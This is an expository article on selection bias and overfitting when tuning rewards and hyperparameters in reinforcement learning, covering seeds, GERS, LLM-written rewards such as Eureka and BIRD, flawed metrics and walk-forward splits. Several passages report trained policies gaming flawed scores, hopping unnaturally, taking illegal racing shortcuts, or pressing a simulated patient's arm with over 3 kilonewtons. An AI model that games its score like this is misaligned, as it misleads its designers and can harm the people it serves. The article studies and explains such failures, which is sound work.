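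In *Quantity vs. Quality*, Hertel, Baldi and Gillen (2020) tuned PPO on two simple balancing tasks and similarly found that repeating runs did not lead to hyperparameters that worked better across seeds. This won't hold at every noise level. If σ were 150 in the example, 15 candidates with four runs each would give a real gain of 48 points, compared with 37 for 60 candidates with one run each.

### Separate seeds for tuning and testing

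The simplest way to remove bias due to lucky seeds is to retrain with the winning reward on new seeds and report only the new scores. In the example, these would average 1,082, the correct score for that reward.

Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) argued for this separation in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* by comparing scores on tuning seeds with scores on test seeds. They tuned hyperparameters, but the same reasoning applies to shaping weights. In Acrobot, one of their tasks, PPO has to swing up a two-link arm. The table gives the Acrobot results for random search and for DEHB, an evolutionary method that screens many settings with short training runs. Lower scores are better, and each is an average over five repetitions of the search.

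| Tuning seeds | DEHB, tuning score | DEHB, test score | Random search, tuning score | Random search, test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 341 | 78 | 137 |
| 3 | 76 | 381 | 88 | 99 |
| 5 | 79 | 465 | 89 | 117 |
| 10 | 156 | 465 | 108 | 100 |

The results for random search are roughly what selection bias would produce. With one tuning seed, the chosen settings scored 78 on that seed and 137 on ten new ones (lower is better), and the gap disappears by ten tuning seeds. DEHB's gap is much larger, and lucky seeds probably don't explain all of it, because settings that averaged 79 over five seeds should not average 465 over ten others unless something else also changed. Eimer and colleagues found that using more than three tuning seeds did not reliably improve test scores, and suggest that averaging over more seeds makes the search harder.

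Fresh seeds also can't show whether the designer passed over a better candidate. Patterson and colleagues warn that a hundred final runs will give a narrow confidence interval around the chosen configuration's score, which can be mistaken for certainty about the best achievable score. In the example, the interval would narrow around 1,082, although the best candidate averages 1,116.

They suggest keeping all the runs from the search, repeatedly resampling each candidate's runs, and recording the winner's score each time. The spread of these scores helps show how uncertain the choice is, but their average still contains selection bias because each score is the maximum of several noisy averages. The designer therefore also needs fresh runs.

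Tuning the reward and the hyperparameters together, as Booth and colleagues recommend and Dierkes and colleagues did in 2024, quickly increases the number of candidates. Combining 60 shaping weights with ten learning rates gives 600. If all were equally good, the winner would score about 1,155, compared with 1,116 for the winner among 60. The extra bias is modest, and re-evaluating the winner on fresh seeds removes it.

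Researchers who compare two methods also have to give both the same amount of tuning. Patterson and colleagues give the example of an algorithm with two hyperparameters, one tested at three values and the other at two, which makes six combinations. A competitor with only one hyperparameter should therefore be tested at six values. By the same rule, researchers who tune an agent's three shaping weights should not compare it with a baseline they ran only with its default settings.

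### Candidates chosen after seeing earlier scores

So far, the designer has fixed all the candidates before seeing any scores. In that case, the bias grows slowly with K. Suppose each error is normal with standard deviation σ. For any t > 0,

exp(t × E[max εᵢ]) ≤ E[exp(t × max εᵢ)] ≤ K × exp(t²σ²/2).

The left inequality holds because the exponential function is convex. The right one holds because exp(t × max εᵢ) is one of the K values exp(t × εᵢ), so it can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms, dividing by t and setting t = √(2 ln K)/σ gives

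E[max εᵢ] ≤ σ√(2 ln K).

If each score averages n independent tests, σ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the bias is at most of order √(log K / n). With σ = 50, the bound on the bias is 143 for 60 candidates and 209 for 6,000. The bound also holds when the candidates' errors are correlated.

Designers usually look at the scores, change the weights and test again on the same environments, which can make the bias much larger. Suppose a designer has 60 optional shaping terms and 25 fixed validation environments. No term has any effect on average, but each raises the score in some environments and lowers it in others, with a standard deviation of 50 points. The average effect of a term over the 25 environments then has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the designer tests each term alone and keeps the best, it will seem to add about 23 points.

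Now suppose the designer uses all 60 results to build one more candidate. It includes every term, with a positive weight if the term raised the validation score and a negative weight if it lowered it. The designer divides all the weights by √60, so that the combined effect varies between environments only as much as a single term's did. If the effects add up, this reward will seem to add

0.8 × 50 × √(60/25) ≈ 62 points,

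where 0.8 is the average size of a standard normal draw, ignoring its sign. On new environments, it adds nothing on average. The false gain is of order √(K/n), which grows much faster than √(log K / n), and the designer needed only 61 tests to produce it.

This is close to a worst case, because the designer combined noise systematically and the effects added up. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the size of the effect in ordinary tuning by training 36,000 models on five classification benchmarks. Each search tried 30 random configurations on a new split of the data. They picked the best configuration from each search twice, once by validation accuracy and once by test accuracy, and compared the test accuracy of the two picks.

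Tuning on the test set raised accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, where the standard deviation between runs was 0.21 to 0.29 points. On MRPC, a small dataset where the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, the gain was 1.0 to 1.6 points and the standard deviation was 1.2 to 1.4. The models' rankings hardly changed on any benchmark. In nearly half of the CIFAR-10 searches, the validation and test data picked the same configuration, so tuning on the test data gained nothing. This is the case where τ is large compared with σ. Fregonara and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which researchers built new test sets for two heavily reused image benchmarks and found that the models kept their rankings.

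These results show that reusing data need not be disastrous, but they are less reassuring for reward tuning. The searches were random, so no configuration depended on earlier scores. Fregonara and colleagues note that adaptive methods could produce larger gaps, and cite evidence that one such method, Bayesian optimisation, can substantially overfit to a validation set. The gap was also largest relative to noise on the small, noisy language tasks, and reinforcement learning is often even noisier.

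Comparing the bias with the variation between single runs makes the bias look too small, because averaging over more runs reduces the variation but not the bias. A bias of half a standard deviation is 2.7 times the standard error of an average over 30 runs. Rankings also held because every model got the same tuning on the test set, which isn't the case when researchers compare a heavily tuned reward with an untuned one.

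### GERS: tuning shaping weights against fixed environments

A recent method for tuning shaping weights shows how a search can produce a real improvement whose cause is unclear. Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that can train in only one environment but has to work in others with different physics. The designer can submit a policy to a set of validation environments but gets back only its score, as might happen if a client agreed to share results but not data. Their method, GERS, uses these scores to tune a shaped reward of the form

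r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + ν · φ(s, a).

Here r is the original reward, φ lists the normalised readings of the agent's state and action, and ν contains a weight between −5 and 5 for each reading. The added term is not potential-based, so it can change which policy is best. The method works as follows:

1. Train a policy with PPO for 30 million steps under the original reward.
2. Draw 60 weight vectors using CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that keeps a bell-shaped distribution over possible weights.
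3. For each vector, copy the current policy and train the copy for 81,920 steps under the corresponding shaped reward.
4. Score each copy by its average return under the original reward in 25 validation environments, with four episodes in each.
5. Shift the CMA-ES distribution towards the best-scoring vectors, and make the best-scoring copy the current policy.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for up to 100 generations.

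In the four standard simulated tasks, the agent balances a pendulum or moves a legged body. Each validation environment sets two physical quantities, such as torso mass and floor friction, to between 0.1 and 3 times their normal values. The search uses the same 25 environments throughout, so a lucky match between a policy and these environments can persist from one generation to the next.

Usaratniwart and colleagues took some precautions against other kinds of luck. They drew new random seeds for the starting positions in every generation, so a policy couldn't keep benefiting from the same favourable starts. All 60 copies in a generation used the same seeds, which made the comparison fairer. They also carried forward the best copy of the current generation rather than the best of all time, because the all-time best score was more likely to be a fluke.

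The final scores come from 100 separate environments drawn from the same range. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five repetitions. The table also includes domain randomization, which trains a single policy on the 25 validation environments and the training environment together.

| Task | PPO, original reward | Domain randomization | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | 527 ± 83 | 907 ± 39 | 927 ± 49 |
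| Hopper | 622 ± 125 | 1,260 ± 298 | 1,674 ± 177 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 ± 1,462 | 4,956 ± 1,759 | 3,992 ± 619 |
| Ant | 2,155 ± 456 | 2,741 ± 511 | 2,566 ± 373 |

The search did not use the test environments, so it could not have inflated the GERS scores in this table. Validation and test scores also rose together during the search, which suggests that GERS did not overfit badly to its 25 environments.

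Usaratniwart and colleagues report that no difference was statistically significant after they corrected for making eight comparisons, but with five repetitions per method, no difference could have been. The smallest p-value their test can produce is 2/252, or 0.0079, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.00625. Every GERS run beat every PPO run on Inverted Pendulum and Hopper, which gave that smallest p-value.

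It is much less clear that the shaped reward caused the improvement. In each generation, GERS trains 60 policies and keeps the one that does best across the validation environments. Because training is random, some would cope better with unusual physics even if all 60 had the same reward, and the search would select for them. In the earlier example, picking the best of 60 noisy candidates gave 82 points of real improvement as well as 82 points of bias. GERS can accumulate these real improvements because each generation starts from the previous winner.

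Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge this confound and suggest that running the method with an unmodified reward would address it. This means setting ν to zero throughout and keeping everything else the same, including the 60 copies, the generations and the selection on 25 environments. If the resulting policies also scored about 1,674 on Hopper, the shaping would have contributed nothing. If they stayed near 622, selection alone could not explain the gain.

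A designer who wants to reuse the reward that GERS returns would also need to train new policies from scratch under it, without selection, to test whether it works by itself. The final policy trained under up to 100 weight vectors in succession, and the returned reward uses only the last of them.

In the paper, the CMA-ES distribution did not narrow during the search, so it never settled on particular weights, although the scores rose. This gives some reason for doubt, because it is what would happen if most of the gain came from selecting policies. Usaratniwart and colleagues instead attribute the lack of narrowing to the short training runs, which make the ranking of weight vectors unreliable. An unreliable ranking could hide a real effect of the weights.

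The budgets were also very different. The search used up to

60 × 100 × 81,920 ≈ 492 million steps,

on top of the initial 30 million, while the PPO baseline trained for 30 million in total. The final GERS policy itself had at most 8.2 million more steps of training than the baseline. Nearly all the extra computation went into copies that the search discarded. Usaratniwart and colleagues defend the shorter baseline by noting that PPO's performance had levelled off by 30 million steps. That answers the objection that PPO needed longer training, but it doesn't tell us what PPO could achieve with selection. For the same number of training steps, they could have trained 17 separate PPO policies and kept the one with the best validation score.

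Usaratniwart and colleagues set the length of the domain randomization run at 50 million steps because its test curve had become stable by then, so the test environments served partly as validation data for that method. The effect is probably small because the curve was flat, and any bias would favour domain randomization over GERS.

### When a few seeds decide the winner

Many comparisons between rewards use only three seeds because training is expensive. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) show how much the result of such a comparison can depend on the seed and the length of training. They trained a small language model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, using three rewards. Exact match gives 1 if the answer matches the reference answer word for word, and 0 otherwise. Token-F1 gives partial credit for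 overlapping words. The third is token-F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for a wrong answer in a valid format.

The table shows the share of questions the model answered exactly right, averaged over seven benchmarks. Each figure is for the best checkpoint (saved version of the model) up to the given number of steps.

| Reward | Seed 42, 180 steps | Seed 43, 180 steps | Seed 43, 230 steps | Seed 44, 180 steps | Seed 44, 312 steps |
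|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-F1 with minimum | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.313 | 0.308 | 0.309 |
| Token-F1 | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.352 |
| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.318 |

These results give no good reason to prefer either token-F1 with a minimum or plain token-F1. The version with a minimum leads for seeds 42 and 43, and plain token-F1 leads for seed 44. On average, the version with a minimum is ahead at 180 steps (0.307 to 0.305), but plain token-F1 is ahead when each seed runs to its full length (0.318 to 0.315).

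The result for exact match is better supported, since it comes last for all three seeds at 180 steps. If the reward made no difference, exact match would come last on all three one time in 27, and some reward would do so one time in nine. But with longer training on seed 44, exact match overtakes token-F1 with a minimum, so the model may just learn more slowly with exact match.

Jayadas and colleagues report each result for the best of 18 to 31 checkpoints, which they chose using the same benchmarks. Every result therefore contains selection bias, and the amount may vary between rewards. They judge that only the gap between exact match and the other rewards for seed 44 is clearly larger than this bias.

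A promising result can weaken when researchers add seeds. In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving*, O'Keeffe (2026) trained agents to rearrange equations step by step. On the larger set of equations, a training run either learned the task or got stuck, depending on the seed. O'Keeffe screened several possible remedies with three seeds each, and only a curriculum that changes how often the agent practises each type of equation succeeded on all three. When O'Keeffe extended the test to eight seeds, the curriculum succeeded on six. The baseline succeeded on three out of five, and the difference is not significant.

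The five added seeds included three successes, the same rate as the baseline. This is a typical effect of selection. If a remedy does nothing and each run has a 60% chance of success, it will succeed on all three seeds 22% of the time. Among seven such remedies, at least one will do so 82% of the time.

Besides the curriculum, which isn't part of the reward, O'Keeffe tested a small reward penalty for repeating the previous action. In an earlier version of the work, O'Keeffe credited the penalty with a 0.03 increase in accuracy, based on single runs that used different seeds for different settings. With the same three seeds for each setting, adding the penalty to the baseline reduced accuracy for every seed, by 0.245 on average. Removing it from the full system raised average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.89.

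Three seeds can still give only weak statistical evidence, because all three results would change in the same direction by chance one time in four. Matching the seeds doesn't remove all the noise either, because parallel training is not exactly repeatable. When O'Keeffe ran the same configuration twice with the same seed, accuracy differed by 0.079 on average and by as much as 0.253. The original gain of 0.03 was smaller than that average difference.

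## Rewards written by language models and selected by benchmark score

Many designers now have a language model write the candidate rewards. The model can write a reward function as a short program almost instantly, so the size of a search depends mainly on how many policies the designer can train. A search may train policies under 40 or 80 candidates and keep the one with the highest benchmark score. This makes it prone to selection bias. It also depends heavily on the benchmark, because the more rewards it tries, the more likely it is to find one whose policy scores well without doing what the designer wanted.

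### How Eureka works

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used the language model GPT-4 to write rewards for simulated robots. Each search works as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines what the robot observes.
2. It writes 16 reward functions, each of which returns a total reward and the value of every component.
3. PPO trains one policy under each reward, and the task metric scores each policy.
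4. The program keeps the reward with the highest score and writes a "reward reflection", a list of the values that the task metric and each component took at several points during training.
5. GPT-4 receives the best reward and its reflection and writes 16 new versions.

The search stops after five rounds and returns the highest-scoring reward from any round. Ma, Liang and colleagues ran five searches per task, producing up to 400 candidate rewards for each task.

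*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round of Eureka on a task where a robot arm must press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, all of which passed the checks for coding errors. After a million training steps with each reward, the best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst in 0%. The program kept the best reward, which had separate terms for reaching, pressing and centring, and gave the language model a record of how each term had changed during training. The language model then used this record to revise the reward. The 89% is a validation score from a single training run. Luck is unlikely to explain the 89-point gap between the best and worst candidates, but it could easily determine which of two good candidates scores higher.

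The reflection gives information that the score lacks. A success rate of 40% doesn't show which part of a reward is failing. If a component's value hardly changes during training, PPO is unable to improve it, and the prompt suggests rescaling, rewriting or dropping it. When Ma, Liang and colleagues reported only the task metric to GPT-4, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

These statistics describe how PPO responds to the reward, so the revisions fit the reward to PPO. Ma, Liang and colleagues also used the same PPO settings to train policies on every final reward. Their results therefore don't show whether the rewards would work with another algorithm, and Booth and colleagues found that hand-written rewards can fail when the algorithm changes.

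With PPO, Eureka's rewards beat the expert-written rewards on 83% of 29 tasks. In *R2E*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran Eureka with a different language model, and it beat the human reward on four of six tasks. In the original experiments, it had matched or beaten the human reward on all nine tasks from the same collection. The change of language model may explain the difference, but so may the original experiments' use of the best of five searches.

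### Why later rounds mostly tune coefficients

Most generated rewards are weighted sums, like the wheeled robot's reward. Once a search has found a sum that works, the easiest way to improve it is to keep the terms and change their weights. Eureka's prompt encourages this by advising the language model to rescale any component that is much larger than the others. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives this reweighting as the likely reason extra rounds bring diminishing gains.

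To see how much rewards change over a search, the researchers measured the distance between each round's best reward and the reference reward, which comes with the environment and is hidden from the language model. Their measure ignores differences due to potential-based shaping. It equals 0 for rewards with the same optimal policies and about 0.7 for unrelated ones. On ten robot-arm tasks, Eureka's best rewards were about 0.2 from the reference. For all four methods tested, the average distance rose by at most 0.06 over five rounds. This is consistent with later rounds making small adjustments but doesn't prove it, because a reward can change a lot while staying equally far from the reference.

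More direct evidence comes from a racing game. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) took one of their best generated rewards and adjusted the weights of all the others to match it as closely as possible. The average correlation with that reward rose to nearly 1, because the language model had been writing nearly the same terms each time with different weights.

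Some newer methods aim for more varied rewards. Chang and colleagues use a language model in three roles: proposing unfamiliar reward terms, combining good rewards, and making cautious repairs such as rescaling coefficients. Their search favours new terms at first and shifts towards the other two roles later, so it also ends mostly in refinement.

Feedback between rounds helps on some hard tasks. The BIRD benchmark (the software behind *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*) includes a test of Eureka with a fixed budget of 16 candidates, split into anywhere from one round of 16 to 16 rounds of one. The split made no difference on seven of ten tasks. On the other three, which included opening a drawer and inserting a peg, the single round did worst.

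Selection bias is worst in the late rounds, because they compare many similar settings of the shaping weights using one noisy training run each.

### Whether the winning reward gets fresh training runs

Ma, Liang and colleagues removed most of this bias by training five new policies under the final reward and averaging their scores. A smaller bias remains because they scored each run by its best of ten checkpoints, as measured by the task metric. Every method had the same number of checkpoints, but taking the maximum favors methods whose scores fluctuate more, and Eureka's average learning curve was less smooth than that of the human rewards. Chang and colleagues also re-evaluated their winning reward on five seeds. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues trained three new policies from scratch, each for five times as long as the policies in the search.

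It is unclear whether the BIRD results come from fresh training. An appendix mentions a "final retrain" of the returned reward, but the paper never describes one. The results for individual tasks show the score of the policy that each search would return, which suggests these scores come from the runs used for selection.

If so, the selection bias depends on the task. On the ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, most of the methods chose rewards by the same success rate that the paper reports, so their scores contain selection bias. On the other 11 tasks, these methods chose by the reference reward, but the paper reports a different quantity, such as distance travelled. Luck can still inflate the reported score, because a policy that happens to train well will tend to score well on both measures.

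Nearly all the methods trained 40 policies per search, so comparisons between methods that select in the same way should be roughly fair. ERA-S and ERA-U differ only in how they rank candidates. ERA-S uses the reference reward (the success rate on Meta-World), while ERA-U uses a vision-language model that judges the behaviour from images. The comparison between them is therefore less fair, and some of ERA-S's lead on Meta-World may be selection bias.

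Both recipes also start each new policy from the best one found so far, whereas most of the competing methods train every policy from scratch. A policy from the fifth round may therefore have had five million training steps instead of one million. As with GERS, a good final policy doesn't prove that the final reward would produce another good one. The effect may be modest, since starting from the best policy did not clearly help when the researchers tested it separately.

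### A search method fitted to its development tasks

A method for finding rewards can overfit to the few tasks its developers used to compare versions of it. Fresh training runs with a reward it found don't detect this, because they only test whether that reward's good score was due to luck, not whether the method works on other tasks.

The BIRD researchers found signs that this is common. They tested 30 design choices, some from published methods and others their own, by adding each to up to three existing methods on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

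- scoring the saved policy with the highest return under its own reward, instead of the last one
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- using task success as the score for candidates
- letting the language model see the last four turns of its conversation

If none of the 30 choices had an effect, about one would still appear to help at the 95% confidence level, so one of the four may be due to chance. The other 26 may work in particular settings, but their benefits didn't carry over reliably to new tasks and methods.

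The researchers' method, ERA-U, was the last of 24 configurations they tried on four development tasks. They started from RDA, which also ranks policies with a vision-language model, and ERA-U beat it by 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.32). For most configurations the interval was about ±0.12, which corresponds to a standard error of 0.06. If none of the 24 were actually better than RDA, the best would still appear to lead it by about 0.12. Several earlier configurations had leads of 0.12 to 0.15, so they could easily have been lucky. ERA-U's lead is harder to explain by luck alone, although the researchers stopped trying configurations when they reached it.

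The last step in the search also changed several things at once. Most configurations trained 24 to 30 policies per search, but ERA-U trained the full 40. It also used a different checkpoint and no longer stopped unpromising runs early. These changes don't affect the comparison with RDA, but they make it impossible to tell which one produced the jump.

ERA-S and ERA-U still ranked first and second after excluding either the four development tasks or all seven tasks used in development. ERA-S's result is more impressive because the researchers did no tuning after they switched the ranking signal.

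The seven excluded tasks may not be the only ones that influenced the recipes. The test of 30 design choices, which drew attention to the checkpoint rule used in ERA-U, also included two window tasks, Hopper and Reacher, that remained in the final ranking. The cleanest test tasks are the six from Assistax, where a robot helps a patient, and HumanoidBench, where a humanoid robot walks or crawls, because the researchers used neither collection in the 30-choice test or the 24-configuration search. However, they scored each Assistax policy only at the end of training, so the checkpoint rule had no effect there.

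### When the score itself is wrong

Excluding the development tasks is a good check on whether a method was fitted to them, but it relies on the benchmark scores being right. Suppose that a policy π gets the score

F(π) = V(π) + b(π) + ε,

where V(π) is how well it does what the designer wants, b(π) is the amount by which the metric misjudges it, and ε is luck. New seeds and environments give a new ε, and averaging many of them brings it close to zero. They leave b(π) in place, because the same rule scores the new data.

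For example, a walking policy might deserve 80 points and receive 80, while a hopping policy deserves 20 and receives 85. A search that selects by score will choose the hopping policy. A hundred new tests will still give 85 and 80, and the designer will become more confident in the wrong choice. The reward that produced hopping is not overfit by Booth and colleagues' definition, because it scores higher than the other reward in every context. The designer can discover the mistake only by judging the policies by something other than this score.

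Two of the BIRD researchers therefore watched 257 video clips of trained policies and rated how fully each policy completed its task and how natural its behaviour looked. They judged naturalness by how closely the behaviour matched how they expected the task to be done. The table compares their completion ratings with the automatic scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task collection | Clips | Average automatic score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
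|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (robot helping a patient) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The scores and ratings agree well on Meta-World, where a viewer can see whether the drawer is open, but poorly on HumanoidBench. HumanoidBench's walking reward multiplies terms for upright posture, a speed near 1 metre per second and low effort, and a robot can satisfy all of these without walking like a person. Of the 67 learned policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural.

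That result is weaker than it sounds, because the raters gave nearly every HumanoidBench policy the lowest mark for naturalness, including those that scored badly. The researchers also picked clips to cover a range of scores, so nine in 67 is not an estimate of how often searches produce such policies. Two policies that they scripted by hand are better evidence. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned rewards comparable to those of the nine. These policies involved no training, so the fault must lie in the reward, not the learning algorithm. Designers can run the same check before a search by scripting a plainly wrong policy and seeing how much reward it earns.

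The most worrying example is a simulated robot that had to scratch a patient's itch. Its policy did well on the reference reward, even though that reward includes terms for contact force. The robot once pressed the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on a separate reward in Assistax that represents the patient's preferences. A search using only the reference reward would have treated this policy as successful.

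The ratings have clear limits. Both raters were authors of the paper and knew the study's purpose, although they didn't know which method had produced each clip. On clips that both rated, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. Hopping may be acceptable to a designer who only needs a robot to cross a room, but no designer can disregard the force on the patient's arm.

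Screening rewards with less computation doesn't prevent overfitting to a metric if the screening relies on that same metric. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) saves computation by first checking whether a candidate reward ranks recorded robot journeys in the same order as a set of simple rules, and it trains policies only for the rewards that pass. It derives the rules from the metrics used to evaluate the final policy, so any mistake in those metrics would affect the screening too.

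### Selection by a visual judge or by people

A vision-language model can select policies without a benchmark score. In RDA and ERA-U, the judge sees 20 frames from an attempt and rates how well the robot completed the task. This worked surprisingly well in the BIRD comparison, where ERA-U ranked above every method that selects by the reference reward except ERA-S and one called REvolve. (REvolve was designed to use human preferences, but the BIRD version replaces them with an automatic score, so its success says nothing about selection by people.)

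The judge was least accurate on high-scoring policies, which are the ones a search has to choose between. Its ratings of them differed from the automatic score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. Some of the disagreement may reflect errors in the automatic scores, but the human ratings were compared with the same scores. The judge also rated some clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and the researchers noticed only when they looked at the clips.

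Another option is to let a language model define the metric. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) use a language model to derive performance measures from a written description of the system and the task. They report results comparable to or better than Eureka's. They also found that the average candidate fails, so finding a good one takes several runs. The designer no longer has to write a metric, but still has to check whether the generated one measures the right thing.

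Ma, Subramanian and colleagues wanted a driver for the game Gran Turismo 7 that wins races, obeys the rules and shows good sportsmanship, which is hard to express as a score. In each round, a language model wrote ten rewards, a filter picked five, and the system trained a policy under each. A vision-language model then compared every pair of policies, using video and numerical data from the races. One of the researchers reviewed the policy with the best overall record and wrote comments for the next round.

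Ten people who knew the game also compared some of the pairs. The model agreed with them 74% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (79%). When the model was given only video, agreement fell to 63%, even though the people had also seen only video. A model that judges video apparently also needs measurements such as speed and position.

The researchers ran three versions of the system ten times each and compared the final policies with GT Sophy, an expert-designed agent that outraces top human players. They counted a policy as valid if it spent no more time off the track or in contact with other cars than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. Finishing position alone would have been a flawed metric because some policies gained places by taking illegal shortcuts.

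| Version | Policies trained per round | Written comments from | Valid policies | Finished higher than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 5 | Researcher | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Single reward | 1 | Researcher | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| No human | 5 | Language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

When a language model wrote the comments, the number of valid policies fell from ten to three, a drop that would happen by chance only about three times in a thousand. The other differences in the table are too small to interpret with ten runs each. The visual judge chose the policies in both versions that trained five, so this experiment shows the value of human comments but doesn't test whether people would have chosen better policies. All the comments came from one researcher, and all the races used one car on one track.

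The filter probably contributed little. It favoured rewards that agreed with the judge's earlier comparisons, but each round added only ten comparisons, and the filter needed about 100 to do clearly better than guessing. It may need even more, because the researchers tested it on 400 comparisons that included the ones it had used.

Ma, Liang and colleagues also found that human comments can improve on a score. Eureka scored a running humanoid by its speed. In a separate search, they replaced the automatic reflection with written human comments on how the robot ran. Twenty students compared videos of the new policy and the original, and a large majority preferred the new one, which ran slightly slower but looked safer and more stable.

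People can also misjudge policies when watching videos. On Assistax, the BIRD raters gave policies an average completion score of 0.45 when the automatic score was 0.24, largely because the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool was touching the patient. From that distance, a viewer could also miss an arm being pressed far too hard, and would need the simulator's force readings to notice it.

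## Held-out evaluation windows for data ordered in time

Designers of agents that trade shares or estimate insurance losses have only one historical record to work with. If they doubt a validation score, they can't generate new data to check it, as a robot designer can by rerunning a simulator. They have to keep part of the record out of training, and a bad choice of which part can make a poor reward function look good.

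### Why a random split fails

Suppose a designer has ten years of daily prices and randomly assigns 80% of the days to training and 20% to validation. About 96% of the validation days will be next to a training day, and neighbouring days share much of their information. For example, an input that averages the last 60 days shares 59 of them with the previous day's average. A policy can learn from the training days that shares fell in March 2020 and score well on the validation days from the same month without learning anything useful about the next crash.

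The same problem arises when outcomes arrive late. *Reinforcement Learning for Micro-Level Claims Reserving* (Avanzi, Richman and colleagues, 2026) points out that if an insurer splits its claims at random, the training data will include final costs that nobody could have known at the time. A random split also breaks up the sequence of decisions. If the reward includes a penalty for trading, today's penalty depends on what the agent held yesterday, so the designer can't score a day on its own.

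Splitting by date avoids these problems, but the designer still has only one history. However many seeds they use to retrain a trading agent, every run will use the same market data from 2020.

### Walk-forward evaluation

In walk-forward evaluation, the designer trains a policy on one window of time, scores it on a later window, then moves both forward and repeats. A sliding training window has a fixed length, so each move adds new data and drops the oldest. An expanding window keeps its starting date and grows. If the first training window is 2010–2012 and each move is one year, the third is 2012–2014 with a sliding window and 2010–2014 with an expanding one. The expanding window gives the learner more data, while the sliding window drops data from conditions that may no longer hold.

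Designers sometimes leave a gap, which finance researchers call an embargo, between the training and evaluation windows. The gap is necessary when training rewards depend on later events. For example, suppose a trading agent's reward is its profit over the next 20 days. Without a gap, the reward on the last day of training depends on prices from the first 20 days of the evaluation window. A 20-day gap keeps those prices out of training.

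Inputs computed from past data are less of a problem when all the training data comes before the evaluation window, because the agent will also have recent data in deployment. But some methods also train on data from after the window. An input that averages the last 60 days of prices then includes evaluation prices in the training data, so the designer needs a gap of about 60 days between the end of the evaluation window and the start of the later training data.

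### The AlphaZeroBeta schedule

Belyakov (2026), in *AlphaZeroBeta*, gives a full walk-forward schedule for an agent that builds market-neutral portfolios. The agent buys some shares and bets against others, so that its profit doesn't depend on whether the market as a whole rises or falls. Its daily reward is

R = (r_p − r_m)/σ_p − λ₁ρ − λ₂ × turnover.

Here r_p and r_m are the returns of the portfolio and the market index, and σ_p is the portfolio's recent volatility. In the penalty terms, ρ is the correlation between the two returns over the last 60 trading days, and turnover measures how much the agent changed its holdings. Belyakov set the shaping weights λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.5 and 0.001.

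The schedule has 22 folds, each with 36 months of training data, six months of validation data and six months of test data. Each fold starts six months after the previous one, and the agent trains from scratch every time.

| Fold | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | July 2010 – June 2013 | July – December 2013 | January – June 2014 |
| 2 | January 2011 – December 2013 | January – June 2014 | July – December 2014 |
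| 3 | July 2011 – June 2014 | July – December 2014 | January – June 2015 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 22 | January 2021 – December 2023 | January – June 2024 | July – December 2024 |

In fold 1, a designer may choose λ₁ and λ₂ using any results up to December 2013. The results for January to June 2014 must not influence that choice, because they are used to test it. In fold 2, those six months are the validation window, so the designer may use them to choose the weights for the next test.

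This overlap makes it easy to leak test results by accident. Suppose the designer wants one pair of weights for every fold and picks the pair with the best average score over all 22 validation windows. Those windows include 21 of the 22 test windows, so only the last six months of 2024 would still be held out. The designer could instead choose new weights in each fold, but the test scores would then evaluate the method of choosing weights rather than any particular pair. To test one pair over the whole period, the designer would have to choose it using only data from before January 2014 and keep it fixed.

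Belyakov chose one pair of weights by hand in pilot experiments and used it throughout, but doesn't say which years those experiments covered. If they included years after 2013, Belyakov chose the weights using data from some of the test windows.

The Sharpe ratio, a common task metric in finance, is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. The agent's annualised Sharpe ratio averaged 1.25 over seven stock indices, compared with 0.86 when Belyakov removed the correlation penalty by setting λ₁ to zero. The penalty raised the ratio in all seven markets, which suggests a real benefit, but part of the measured gain may be due to selection bias. The choice of λ₂, the weight on the trading penalty, probably mattered much less, because the trading penalty is only 0.00056 a day at the agent's average turnover of 0.56, while the penalty for a correlation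 of 0.5 is 0.25.

Belyakov describes no gap between the windows. This should do little harm, because each reward depends on returns only one day ahead and training always comes first. A more serious leak affects the Shanghai index. Without its full membership history, Belyakov used the February 2025 list of companies for every year, which excludes companies that had left the index by then. The agent had its highest Sharpe ratio in Shanghai, 1.63, but it reached 1.61 on the S&P 500 with the correct historical membership, so this leak can't explain the overall result.

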